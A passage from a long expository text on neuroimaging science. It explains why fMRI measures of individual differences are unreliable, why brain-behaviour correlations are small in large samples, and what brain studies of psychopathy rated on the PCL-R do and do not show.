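| Volume of structures below the cortex | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The anatomical results show that MRI can measure stable differences between people, so the low reliability comes from the tasks and from how researchers score them. Few people were scanned twice, which makes the estimate for any single task rough, but none of the eleven tasks reached a reliability of 0.5 in its target region.

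Part of the problem is subtraction. Researchers usually score a person's response as activity in one condition minus activity in another, such as faces minus shapes. Subtraction removes much of what is stable about the person, because someone with high activity in one condition tends to have high activity in the other, but it keeps the noise from both. If two conditions have equal variances, a reliability of *R* each and a correlation of *c* with each other, the reliability of the difference is

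(*R* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With *R* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.7, this comes to 0.33. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* reports this pattern over a year. Activity in the separate task conditions had good reliability in some brain regions, but the contrast between judging oneself and judging others had poor reliability.

Behavioural tests can also be unreliable at measuring differences between people. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and nearly everyone is slower when the word spells a different colour. But Elliott's team cites a reliability of only 0.45 for individual scores. Other behavioural scores are much more reliable. In *The YOUth cohort study*, behavioural measurements from an inhibition task had an average reliability of 0.85. Brain measurements from the same task averaged 0.44 and 0.52 for two different contrasts,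 so performance would have been a better basis for ranking those people.

### Correlations between noisy measures

Unreliable measurement multiplies the true correlation by √(reliability of brain measure × reliability of outcome). Suppose that the true correlation between a brain response and aggression is 0.30, the brain measure has a reliability of 0.40, and the aggression measure has a reliability of 0.70. The observed correlation will be

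0.30 × √(0.40 × 0.70) = 0.16

A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9 per cent of the variance between people, and one of 0.16 accounts for about 2.5 per cent. The weaker correlation is also harder to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, researchers would need about 85 people if both measures were perfectly reliable, but about 310 with these reliabilities. The median fMRI study has fewer than 30 participants.

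The reliability of the behavioural measure matters as much in this formula as the reliability of the scan. Psychologists often don't know it, because studies have rarely reported it for tasks such as the Stroop, according to *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task*. The joint reliability of the two measures limits how accurate any prediction can be, according to a 2024 paper by Gell and colleagues cited in Bijsterbosch's *Balancing sample size and scan duration in functional MRI studies* (2026). In the example above, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.53.

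Repeating the measurements raises the highest correlation that can be observed between them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the aggression measure over four occasions would increase its reliability from 0.70 to 0.90, and averaging the brain measure over six scans would increase its reliability from 0.40 to 0.80. The observed correlation would then be about 0.25.

Some researchers rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. This is reasonable if they want to know how brains and behaviour are related, but it does not improve a forecast from one noisy scan, because the observed correlation still limits the forecast's accuracy. The formula also assumes that errors are random. If restless people move their heads in every scan and this distorts the images in the same way each time, the distortion will make the measure more reliable but less valid.

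### Fifty thousand brains

Even reliable brain measures are only weakly related to behaviour. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined brain-wide association studies, which look for correlations between ordinary variation in people's brains and their cognitive abilities or psychiatric symptoms. It used three datasets totalling about 50,000 people: the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study of American children aged nine and ten, the Human Connectome Project, and the UK Biobank, whose participants were aged 40 to 69.

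Most of the analysis used data from 3,928 ABCD children who had kept still enough in the scanner. The data for each child included cortical thickness at many points and the resting-state connectivity of many pairs of regions, which is how closely activity in the two regions rises and falls together while a person lies at rest. Correlating these with 41 measures of cognition, mental health and demographics gave about 11 million correlations. Their median size, ignoring sign, was 0.01, and the largest 1 per cent were at least 0.06. The largest correlation that was replicated in a separate half of the sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance.

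Measurement noise cannot explain most of the weakness of these correlations. Reliability was above 0.96 for cortical thickness and 0.90 for the main cognitive score, so noise would reduce a correlation between them by only about 7 per cent. Connectivity was noisier, with a reliability of 0.48 in these children. Correcting the correlation of 0.16 for noise raises it to about 0.24, which is still small.

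Earlier studies had often reported correlations above 0.2, which small samples can produce by chance. Height and weight correlate at 0.63 among ABCD children, but Marek and Laumann (2024), in *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging*, point out that a researcher who measured only 25 of them could find a correlation as low as 0.25 or as high as 0.95. For the much weaker brain correlations, the 99 per cent range at that sample size was about 0.52 either side of the true value, so two teams that each scanned 25 people could reach opposite conclusions.

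Journals worsen the problem by favouring significant results. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant result is at least four times the true size, and a second team that looks for an effect that large will probably fail to find it. In the ABCD data, Marek and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of significant single-measure correlations replicated when both samples had fewer than 500 people, compared with 25 per cent when each sample had almost 2,000.

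Stricter statistical thresholds do not solve the problem. Researchers who test millions of correlations normally require stronger evidence for each one, to avoid false positives, but in a small sample only the most exaggerated correlations can meet that standard. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, a study would need 2,200 people at the ordinary threshold and 9,500 at the stricter one.

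The largest correlation between brain connectivity and fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) was 0.21 among 900 people in the Human Connectome Project, 0.12 in the ABCD sample and 0.07 among more than 32,000 people in the UK Biobank. Marek and Laumann attribute the decline to sample size. That probably explains most of it, because when Marek's team cut all three datasets to 900 people, the cutoffs for the top 1 per cent of correlations were similar, at 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09. The remaining difference could come from scan length, since the Human Connectome Project scanned each person at rest for an hour and the UK Biobank for six minutes.

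Marek's team concluded that studies of this kind need thousands of participants, but did not extend this to all brain imaging. Small samples can still map the average organisation of the brain, show the effects of brain damage, or follow changes in the same people over time.

### Models that use the whole brain

The correlations above each involve one brain measure. A multivariate model uses a weighted sum of many measures. The decoders in the previous section do this too, but here the model predicts a lasting difference between people. In Marek's data, such a model predicted children's crystallised intelligence (roughly, acquired knowledge) with a correlation of 0.39 between predicted and actual scores. The correlation for the best single connection was 0.16.

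Models that predict behaviour from brain measures can overfit, which means they pick up chance patterns in the sample they were trained on. Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from the UK Biobank in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*. They searched for the combination of brain measures and the combination of behavioural measures that correlated most strongly with each other. With 162 brain measures, 43 behavioural measures and only 50 people, the correlation was 1.00. The same combinations correlated at −0.03 in people whose data had not been used to find them.

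Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied to Marek's team that multivariate models avoid many of the weaknesses of testing one brain location at a time. They considered a sample large enough if a significant result had at least an 80 per cent chance of being significant again in a new sample of the same size. By that standard, a model that predicts overall cognitive ability needs about 75 people if it uses resting-state connectivity, or about 200 if it uses cortical thickness.

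Kotikalapudi, Kincses and colleagues (2025), in *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, applied the same standard to diffusion MRI, which traces the movement of water along the fibres that connect brain regions. They tried to predict 58 characteristics of participants in the Human Connectome Project, and 21 met the standard with samples of up to 425 people. Half of the stable, trait-like characteristics met it, compared with 19 per cent of those that fluctuate, such as emotional states. This makes sense because the brain's wiring changes slowly and is unlikely to reflect a passing mood.

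The successes are less impressive as evidence about dispositions. Sex and physical strength were the easiest characteristics to predict. Anger also met the standard, but the correlation between predicted and actual scores in the second sample was at most 0.14, so the predictions explained at most about 2 per cent of the variance. Kotikalapudi and colleagues argue that if a model needs more than about 400 people to replicate, its effect is too small to be of much practical use, and scanning thousands more would not change that. They still want large samples for testing whether a model is fair and works in new populations.

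The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Getting a significant result twice is easier than accurately estimating how strong a relationship is. Marek's team maintained that their own multivariate models needed large samples even to replicate a significant result, and Marek and Laumann add that some replications in samples of a few hundred relied on models trained on much larger samples. They accept that multivariate models have improved replicability for cognitive abilities, but say that nobody has achieved the same for mental health with moderately sized samples. Tendencies such as aggression or callousness seem more like psychiatric symptoms than like vocabulary scores, so the cognitive results are weak grounds for expecting brain measures to track these tendencies reliably.

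### Longer scans, repeated scans and wider samples

With a fixed number of scanner hours, researchers can scan many people briefly or fewer people for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) worked out this trade-off for nine datasets in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*. In their theory, a prediction about a person combines the average for everybody with how far that person departs from it. Uncertainty in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people used to train the model. Uncertainty in the departure shrinks in proportion to 1/(*N* × *T*), where *T* is the scan time per person, because more people improve the model's weights and longer scans improve the measurement of each person's brain.

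Longer scans reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. That kind dominates in scans of up to about 20 minutes, where doubling the scan time helps nearly as much as doubling the number of people. Beyond that, adding people helps more. In the Human Connectome Project, when 200 people were scanned for 14 minutes each, the model's predictions of cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.33 with the true scores. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised the correlation to 0.45, while extending the scans to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40. But recruiting people is expensive. When the team included that cost, 30-minute scans were the best value on average, saving 22 per cent compared with 10-minute scans.

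This is good advice for planning a study, but studies still need large samples. Bijsterbosch notes that even with 30-minute scans, a study needs 900 people to reach 80 per cent of the maximum accuracy and 2,500 to reach 90 per cent. The maximum itself may be low. Ooi and colleagues focused on characteristics that their models could predict with a correlation above 0.1, which excluded 30 of the 59 in the Human Connectome Project. A model used outside the laboratory also has to work for people outside the dataset it was trained on, and Bijsterbosch cites work by Rosenblatt and colleagues in which longer scans improved predictions within a dataset but not for people in a different one.

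Dense sampling takes the opposite approach and collects a lot of data from a few people. In *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, Freund, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 people who each performed the Stroop task in six scanning sessions. The last three sessions typically took place several months after the first three. They argue that the usual estimates of reliability are too low. Researchers normally average a person's responses over all the trials in a session and then correlate the averages between sessions, but an average over a limited number of trials still contains noise from those trials. A hierarchical model separates the variation between trials, sessions and people, so it can estimate how stable people's responses would be without the trial noise.

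With this method, reliability was close to its maximum in many frontal and parietal regions. Hierarchical models alone tend to give very uncertain estimates when trials are noisy, so Freund and colleagues made the estimates more precise by also using patterns of activity across each region, weighted to suppress the noise. The result suggests that people differ in lasting ways when they perform this task. It does not make a single short scan any more accurate, because the score from that scan still contains trial noise. The study measured how stable the brain responses were, and its sample of 27 is far too small to establish how strongly they relate to behaviour in other settings.

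Researchers can also get a larger correlation by recruiting participants who differ more from one another, because a correlation depends partly on how much people vary. Suppose a brain measure correlates with impulsiveness at 0.10 in the general population. If researchers recruit extra people from both extremes, so that the spread of impulsiveness doubles, the same underlying relationship will produce a correlation of about 0.20.

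*Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) tested such designs on the relationship between age and total grey matter volume. Sampling mostly young and old participants from the UK Biobank made the standardised effect 60 per cent larger than sampling mostly middle-aged participants. It also cut the number of people needed for 80 per cent replicability from about 200 to under 100. Age has a stronger relationship with the brain than most behaviour does, so these figures overstate the likely benefit for studies of impulsiveness or aggression. A wider sample also makes a relationship easier to detect, but a reader who takes the larger correlation at face value will overestimate how well the measure separates ordinary people, for whom the correlation is still 0.10.

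### Personality and substance use in 2026

In *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat a study of 71 people that had linked extraversion and neuroticism to the organisation of brain networks. The original study had found, for example, a correlation of 0.345 between extraversion and the tendency of connected regions to form tight clusters. In a new sample of 84 people, Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues found none of the nine reported links they tested.

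The original study ran hundreds of tests and allowed each a 1 in 90 chance of a false positive, so about ten false positives were to be expected. Jajcay and colleagues applied the same lenient threshold to their own data, and a similar number of links passed, but they were different ones. None remained significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

This result counts heavily against correlations of the size first reported, since the new sample had a 75 to 95 per cent chance of detecting each of them. It is weak evidence against smaller ones, because a sample of 84 would have had only about an 8 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10. The researchers say that a link between personality and brain connectivity may exist but be subtler than people had thought. The two studies also used different personality questionnaires, although scores on them correlate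 substantially.

Wang's team also asked whether studying a more specific group would allow smaller samples. They compared the full UK Biobank sample with three groups: healthy people, people with high blood pressure, and people with a history of using psychoactive substances such as alcohol, opioids or cocaine. All four needed about 500 people before the results replicated. But after training on 487 people, the correlation in new people was 0.24 for the substance-use group and 0.15 for the healthy group. The healthy group needed 1,116 people to reach 0.24.

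Hundreds of people may be enough to link brain measures to behaviour when researchers choose the group well. Wang and colleagues predicted performance on cognitive tests, the easier target, and could not say why prediction worked better in the substance-use group. Substance use may affect both the brain's wiring and cognition, which would strengthen the association between them. If so, a model trained on this group might work poorly for people whose low scores have some other cause.

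### People whom a model gets wrong

A model can be right about most people and consistently wrong about the rest. Suppose researchers train a model to identify impulsive people from brain scans, but it learns to detect only the effects of bad sleep, which it does perfectly. Half the people in the training sample are impulsive, and 80 per cent of those sleep badly, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The model will classify 80 per cent of the sample correctly. But it will be wrong about every impulsive person who sleeps well and every calm person who sleeps badly, and scanning them again will not help, because the error isn't random. In a group of night-shift workers who all sleep badly, it will classify everyone as impulsive.

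Computer scientists call this shortcut learning. Marek and Laumann mention a system for recognising pneumonia in medical images that had learned to use hospital codes instead of the state of the lungs. They also looked for a shortcut in the ABCD data. They trained models on the connectivity of 400 children at a time to predict scores on a questionnaire about inhibition and motivation, and tested them on 1,964 others. The models predicted poorly when the training group contained only children who slept well, and better when it included children with sleep problems. Marek and Laumann suggest that the models may have been learning about sleep. Another possible explanation is that leaving out bad sleepers also leaves out many children with extreme scores, and a model learns less when scores vary less. In either case, the average accuracy does not show for whom the model worked.

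Models can also use body size as a shortcut. Kotikalapudi's team checked their models of Human Connectome Project data and found that most predictions depended partly on the total volume inside the skull. Such a model may work well for people whose head size is typical for the trait and badly for everyone else.

The same thing can happen to whole social groups. Most participants in the large datasets were white: 76 per cent in the Human Connectome Project, 73 per cent in the ABCD study and 95 per cent in the UK Biobank. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its total error, and a small group contributes little to that total. If a model is right about 72 per cent of the majority and only 50 per cent of a minority that makes up a twentieth of the sample, its overall accuracy is still 71 per cent, which makes it hard to notice that the model does no better than chance on the minority.

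Ooi's team suggested scanning members of under-represented groups for longer to compensate for their smaller numbers. Bijsterbosch doubts that this would be enough. She cites preliminary work that found more variation in brain and behavioural measures among Black participants than among white ones, and longer scans of a few people cannot capture variation among people who were not scanned. Adding participants helps only if they resemble the people the model will be used on, so another 10,000 UK Biobank volunteers would do little to show whether it works for American prisoners.

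### Differences between people and changes within one person

A correlation found across people can also fail to hold within any one of them over time. People who exercise a lot tend to have a slower pulse than people who don't, but everyone's pulse speeds up during exercise. The invented figures below show how the same thing could happen with a brain measure. Ana and Ben each have three scans, a week apart, and rate how irritable they have been.

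| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's brain response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ana's irritability | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben's brain response | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben's irritability | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Ben has the stronger response on average and is the more irritable of the two. But each of them is least irritable in the week when their response is strongest. One can separate the two relationships by writing

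irritability = *a* + *b* × (person's average response) + *w* × (this week's response − person's average)

Here *b*, the slope between people, is 1, and *w*, the slope within a person, is −1. If we ignore which person each point comes from and fit a single line to all six, its slope is about 0.54, which is a wrong estimate of both *b* and *w*. Kang and colleagues found that commonly used models for repeated scans make this mistake by assuming that *b* and *w* are equal, which can make effects look smaller and harder to replicate. Estimating the two slopes separately avoids the problem.

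Marek and Laumann cite a study that repeatedly measured the brains and symptoms of people with depression. It found one neural signature for lasting differences in depression and another for changes in state, which suggests that the distinction matters for psychiatric symptoms.

Most of the studies in this section scanned each person once, or used repeat scans only to check reliability, so they estimate *b*, which is the right number for judging which of two strangers is likely to be more irritable. A doctor who scans a patient before and after treatment to learn whether the patient has become less irritable needs *w*. Researchers can estimate *w* by scanning the same people repeatedly, and Marek's team recommends such designs because they often give more reliable measurements and larger effects. But a large *w* would not help the doctor compare the patient with anyone else, since two people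 with the same response this week may have very different averages.

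## Do people with psychopathy have recognisably different brains?

When Kent Kiehl testified that Brian Dugan's brain resembled those of other psychopaths, he assumed that experts can identify psychopaths and that psychopaths' brains differ from other people's in some shared way. Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Most researchers measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. The PCL-R is a rating scale rather than an internal measurement. When researchers report a brain difference "in psychopaths", they have usually compared people who were rated high with people who were rated low, or with volunteers who were not rated at all.

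### How the checklist works

A trained rater interviews the person, reads their prison or hospital file, and scores each of 20 items as 0 (does not apply), 1 (applies to some extent) or 2 (applies). The total runs from 0 to 40. Eighteen items belong to one of two factors, and *Predicting Institutional Violence* identifies the two that belong to neither.

| | Items | Maximum score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
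| Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective) | 8 | 16 | Lying, grandiosity, lack of remorse, lack of empathy |
| Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial) | 10 | 20 | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility, juvenile delinquency, criminal versatility |
| Neither | 2 | 4 | Promiscuity, many short marriages |

Researchers disagree about the PCL-R cut-off for psychopathy. North American studies usually use 30. Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, used 20, because European offenders tend to score lower and only 26 per cent of a German forensic sample had reached 25. However, the case for a lower European cut-off is not clear-cut, because *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* gives the same average, 16.5, for offenders in German-speaking countries and in North America when raters use only the file. File-only ratings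 can also be lower than ratings that include an interview, and *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* describes cut-offs from 25 for file-only ratings to 30 for full ones.

These choices affect who is in the comparison. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) defined low psychopathy as a score of 20 or less, so a man who scored exactly 20 would be in its low group but in Pieperhoff's psychopathic group. A man could also pass a cut-off of 20 without showing any of the coldness that most people associate with psychopathy, because full marks on factor 2 and the two separate items total 24. To reach 30, he would need at least 6 points from factor 1.

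Factor 2 also makes some claims about the checklist circular. It counts juvenile delinquency and, as *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy* notes, criminal versatility, which is the variety of a person's offences. People with long and varied criminal records are more likely to offend again, so part of the PCL-R's power to predict crime comes from earlier crime. Suppose that total scores are the sum of a personality part and a criminal-record part, which vary equally and are unrelated. If the record correlates with later offending at 0.40 and personality does not correlate with it at all, the total will still correlate with later offending at

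0.40 / √2 = 0.28

The 0.28 alone does not show that callousness leads to crime. A criminal record is a reasonable basis for forecasting crime, but a successful forecast is not evidence that the checklist has found an inner cause. Brain studies have the same problem, because a brain measure that correlates with factor 2 may reflect anything that tends to accompany a long record, including drug use and years in prison.

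### Agreement between raters

In research settings, raters agree well. *Predicting Institutional Violence* cites an intraclass correlation of 0.87, but in ordinary practice the figures range from 0.45 to 0.92. The standard deviation of scores among Radecki's prisoners was about 7 points. With that spread, the difference between two raters' scores for the same man has a standard deviation of

7 × √(2 × (1 − agreement))

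This is about 3.6 points when agreement is 0.87 and 7.3 points when it is 0.45. At 7.3 points, the choice of rater could easily decide whether a man whose true score is near the cut-off counts as a psychopath.

Raters seem to agree less about personality than about conduct. In *Psychopathic traits and offender characteristics*, trained raters scored 20 psychiatric reports on Finnish homicide offenders. Their agreement was 0.74 for factor 1 (personality) and 0.92 for factor 2 (conduct). Raters can read about convictions in the file, but they have to judge for themselves whether someone's remorse is shallow. The formula for noisy measures in the previous section implies that rater disagreement alone would shrink factor 1's correlations with brain measurements by about 14 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for factor 2.

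Experts may agree less in a trial than raters do in research. Research raters often train together and have no stake in the result, whereas in court each side may choose and pay its own expert. If each expert leaned three points towards the side that hired them, a man whom both would otherwise have scored at 29 would get 32 from the prosecution's expert and 26 from the defence's. Hiring more experts for each side would not remove this bias. In The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About 'Psychopaths'?*, the forensic psychologist Henry Richards says that ethical clinicians offer evidence for their scores. The other side can at least challenge that evidence.

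### Three accounts of the psychopathic brain

James Blair's theory centres on the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. According to Deming and Koenigs's (2020) summary in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, Blair proposes that deficits in this circuit prevent psychopathic people from connecting good and bad outcomes with their own actions. For example, most children who hit a playmate and see him cry come to feel bad about hitting, and a child who did not learn this would have less reason to stop.

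Kiehl thinks the problem is more widespread and involves the paralimbic system, a set of connected regions that includes Blair's two regions as well as the insula, the front and back of the cingulate cortex, the tip of the temporal lobe and the parahippocampal gyrus. Part of the evidence is that people with damage to some of these regions can show deficits like those of psychopaths. If Kiehl is right, psychopaths should have less grey matter in the paralimbic system.

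Adrian Raine and Yaling Yang have emphasised anatomical differences, especially in the prefrontal cortex. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues, 2020) describes work in which "unsuccessful" psychopaths had markedly less grey matter than healthy people, while "successful" ones, who had avoided conviction, did not. Raine's team also found that the front of the hippocampus was larger on the right than on the left in unsuccessful psychopaths, compared with successful ones and controls. If these findings are right, some of the differences may reflect impulsivity or getting caught more than callousness.

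The three accounts overlap so much that a smaller orbitofrontal cortex, for instance, would fit all of them. They are easier to test together, by checking whether people with psychopathy consistently have less tissue or less activity in the regions named.

### Null results missing from reviews

Many review articles say they do. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) checked whether those reviews reported the original studies accurately. They found 38 structural MRI studies of adults rated on the PCL-R or its short version. From each study they recorded every region the researchers had set out to examine and any other region with a significant result, counting left and right separately. If a study named a region in its introduction and never mentioned it again, they counted that region as a null result. They then recorded every structural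 finding mentioned in 45 reviews, including two meta-analyses.

| | Original studies | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All effects | 791 | 1,001 |
| Null | 507 (64.1%) | 90 (9.0%) |
| Effects in the amygdala | 13 | 116 |
| Null | 6 (46%) | 3 (2.6%) |

The reviews contain more effects than the studies because many reviews cite the same ones.

Reviewers omitted null results even for the amygdala, which is central to the main theories. This counts against the idea that they were justifiably leaving out regions that no theory mentions. When Jalava and colleagues removed four exploratory studies, 67 per cent of the remaining results were null. Removing one very large study, which had contributed 312 of the 791 effects, raised the null share to 68 per cent.

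Reviews that searched the literature systematically were no better than others at reporting null results. Fifteen reviews recommended using the findings in forensic settings, such as to judge criminal responsibility or predict crime. Only about 5 per cent of the effects these fifteen reported were null, and all of them concluded that psychopathy has a neurobiological basis. Jalava and colleagues found just one review that reported the null results comprehensively, and it was among the least cited.

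Reviewers may have left out some null results without meaning to mislead anyone. For example, one early study measured the hippocampus in thin slices, which produced 40 comparisons, 38 of them null. A reviewer who summarised that study in one sentence would have left out most of its null results. Jalava and colleagues suggest convention, reviewers' expectations and journals' preference for positive findings as possible explanations. Whatever the cause, someone who read only the reviews would think the evidence far more consistent than it is.

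### What a count of significant results can show

A study can fail to detect a real difference, so the null results in 64 per cent of the tests do not show that psychopaths' brains are normal in most respects. Suppose that some region is smaller in psychopaths by half a standard deviation, and that each study compares 20 psychopaths with 20 other people. About 66 per cent of these studies will get a null result, even if every study is done properly. So 64 per cent of the tests might be null even if psychopaths differed in every region that researchers examined.

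The positive results are no easier to interpret. Jalava and colleagues counted 36 per cent of results as positive, far more than the 5 per cent or so that properly conducted tests would produce by chance at the usual threshold if there were no differences. But researchers can raise the share of positive results by trying several analyses or by reporting only the significant ones. In one of the 38 studies, all 19 recorded effects were positive because the researchers had reported no others. Nobody knows how many studies with null results were never published.

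A count of significant results also leaves out their direction and size. The seven positive findings for the amygdala were four reductions in volume, one enlargement, one difference in surface shape and one curved relationship between volume and PCL-R score. If reductions and enlargements were equally likely, at least four of the five volume differences would be reductions about 19 per cent of the time, so this pattern only weakly supports the theories. Estimates of the size of the differences, with margins of error, would be much more informative than a count.

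### Thirty-nine men in Germany

Pieperhoff's team, which included Raine, combined three German samples and compared 39 men who scored 20 or more on the PCL-R with 39 men of similar age. The psychopathic group came from forensic hospitals and parole offices, while the controls had answered public advertisements and did not take the PCL-R. The researchers measured the volumes of hundreds of brain regions arranged in a hierarchy, from the whole brain down to small areas. To limit false positives, they accepted a result for a small region only if the larger structures containing it had also passed the statistical test.

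Within the psychopathic group, no region's volume was associated with factor 1 after this correction, and none was associated with the total score. Men with higher factor 2 scores tended to have smaller volumes in many brain regions. The associations that remained after the correction were in the subthalamic nucleus, part of the left thalamus, the midbrain and the pons, all deep in the brain.

Pieperhoff and colleagues suggest that factor 2 reflects a fault in circuits that help control behaviour and run from the frontal cortex through these deep structures and back. They also note that some patients became more impulsive or aggressive after doctors electrically stimulated the subthalamic nucleus. This evidence from an intervention matters because location alone would be weak evidence, since it would rely on reverse inference.

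The null result for factor 1 is weak evidence that there is no association. If the true correlation were 0.20, a study of 39 men would detect it less than a quarter of the time, even in a single uncorrected test. The researchers speculate that factor 1 traits may not reflect brain damage, since many regions tended to be larger in men who scored high on them, but none of those associations was significant after correction.

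The psychopathic men's brains were 1.45 per cent smaller overall than the controls'. The differences in the cortex and the right side of the forebrain also remained significant after correction, but none in smaller regions did. Pieperhoff and colleagues think the loss may be in different places in different people. Alternatively, particular regions may have differed by too little for the study to detect.

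### Meta-analyses of activity and anatomy

Pooling studies should help with low power. Deming and Koenigs pooled 460 peak locations from 25 fMRI studies in which researchers had searched the whole brain for activity related to psychopathy during some task. For each point in the brain, they calculated the share of comparisons with a peak within 10 mm, giving more weight to larger samples. They then tested whether peaks clustered there more than randomly scattered peaks would.

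Psychopathy was associated with less activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex, as Kiehl's theory predicts. It was also associated with more activity in the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people think about themselves and usually less active when they concentrate on an outside task. The right amygdala was also more active in people with psychopathy, although Blair's account predicts that it would be less active.

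An earlier meta-analysis had found the opposite in the right amygdala, and Deming and Koenigs replicated none of its findings. They attribute this partly to the earlier analysis's method, which counted individual peaks, so a study that reported many peaks could dominate the result. In Deming and Koenigs' own collection, a single study of 46 people supplied 109 of the 460 peaks. The earlier analysis also mixed results for particular traits with results for psychopathy as a whole.

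However, their method required them to leave out 68 studies that had examined only regions chosen in advance, and such studies supply much of the evidence for an underactive amygdala. A meta-analysis of moral tasks, *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, also found less activity in the right amygdala. This is only partly independent support for the earlier result, because meta-analyses in a small field tend to pool many of the same experiments.

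The amygdala may respond differently in different tasks, or some parts of it may be overactive and others underactive, as Deming and Koenigs suggest. Either would rule out the simple theory that psychopaths have an underactive amygdala. Most of the individual findings may also be noise, since Elliott's team found that task measurements from deep brain regions vary a good deal when researchers scan the same person twice.

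The results of the main structural meta-analysis, which Stéphane De Brito and colleagues published in 2021, fit the theories better than anything in the fMRI literature does. According to Pieperhoff's team, it pooled seven studies and found that higher scores on either factor were associated with less grey matter. For factor 1, the regions included the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides. *Evil's Anatomy* also cites it for reduced grey matter in the medial orbitofrontal and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

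Another survey of the literature found the opposite for factor 2. *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population* collected 22 peak locations in the frontal cortex from studies of psychopathy, and at all 22, people with higher factor 2 scores had more grey matter. These are not 22 independent findings, because several peaks can come from one study. Still, two surveys of the same small literature disagree about whether a group has more tissue or less, so neither provides a dependable sign of psychopathy.

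### Eight hundred men in American prisons

Radecki's team, which included Kiehl, had far more data than earlier teams. They took a mobile scanner to prisons and analysed scans of 804 men, all rated on the PCL-R. They measured the thickness and surface area of the cortex, which together determine its volume, instead of measuring grey matter volume itself. Based on earlier work, they expected both measures to be lower in psychopathic men.

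They found the reverse. Men with higher factor 1 scores had a larger surface area in 103 of the 360 regions examined, and a smaller area in none. Factor 2 was associated with area in only three regions, again positively. Thickness was positively associated with factor 1 in 16 regions and negatively in six. When the team compared the 178 men who scored 30 or more with the 289 who scored 20 or less, the high scorers had a larger total surface area but no difference in thickness.

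Other features of the study make the result more credible than most. All the men were prisoners, so imprisonment is a less likely explanation than in a comparison with volunteers from outside. The researchers also tested their model's predictions on men whose data they had not used to build it. Among these men, surface area explained 8 per cent of the variance in factor 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 13 per cent) and thickness explained 6 per cent. Neither measure predicted factor 2.

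Both this finding and the German study's could be correct. In the German study, only factor 2 had associations that survived correction, but those were in the brainstem and other deep structures, whereas Radecki and colleagues measured only the cortex. The conflict with the theories is harder to resolve. The larger areas were most pronounced in paralimbic regions, which fits Kiehl's theory, but that theory predicts less grey matter there. Radecki and colleagues say future work will have to reconcile the two.

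The differences are also much too small to recognise in one person's scan. The high and low groups differed in total surface area by 0.39 standard deviations. If surface area follows a bell curve in both groups, its AUROC for telling high scorers from low scorers would be only about 0.61. Even this overstates how well the measure would work, because the comparison leaves out the 337 men with intermediate scores, who would be the hardest to classify.

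### Drugs, medication and head injuries

A brain difference between psychopaths and other people may have nothing to do with psychopathy. Suppose that heavy drinking shrinks the brain by 3 per cent, and that 70 per cent of high scorers drink heavily compared with 30 per cent of controls. The high scorers' brains will then be smaller on average by

(0.70 − 0.30) × 3% = 1.2%

The figures in this example are invented, but the result is close to the 1.45 per cent in the German study. Pieperhoff and colleagues acknowledge that substance use or intelligence could have influenced their group comparison. They think these influences are less likely to have affected their results for the two factors, because the psychopathic men probably resembled one another more than they resembled the controls. This is doubtful for factor 2, which by their own description includes substance misuse, so men with higher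 factor 2 scores may have taken more drugs.

Researchers can adjust for substance use statistically, but whether they should depends on what causes what. If drugs change the brain and also lead to behaviour that raises psychopathy scores, failing to adjust creates a false link between brain and psychopathy. If an inherited brain difference makes people impulsive, and impulsive people take more drugs, adjusting removes part of a real link. Radecki's high scorers had used substances for longer than the low scorers. Adjusting for this and for race hardly changed the results, so drugs are unlikely to explain the larger surface area.

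That adjustment does not cover medication or head injuries. Psychiatric medication is probably more common among forensic patients than among community volunteers, so a comparison between the two groups may pick up its effects. An injury to the frontal lobes can make someone more impulsive, so it might cause both the scan result and the behaviour. The brain difference would then be real and relevant to conduct, but it would not show that psychopathy is a disorder of brain development.

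### Larsen's conclusion and the replies

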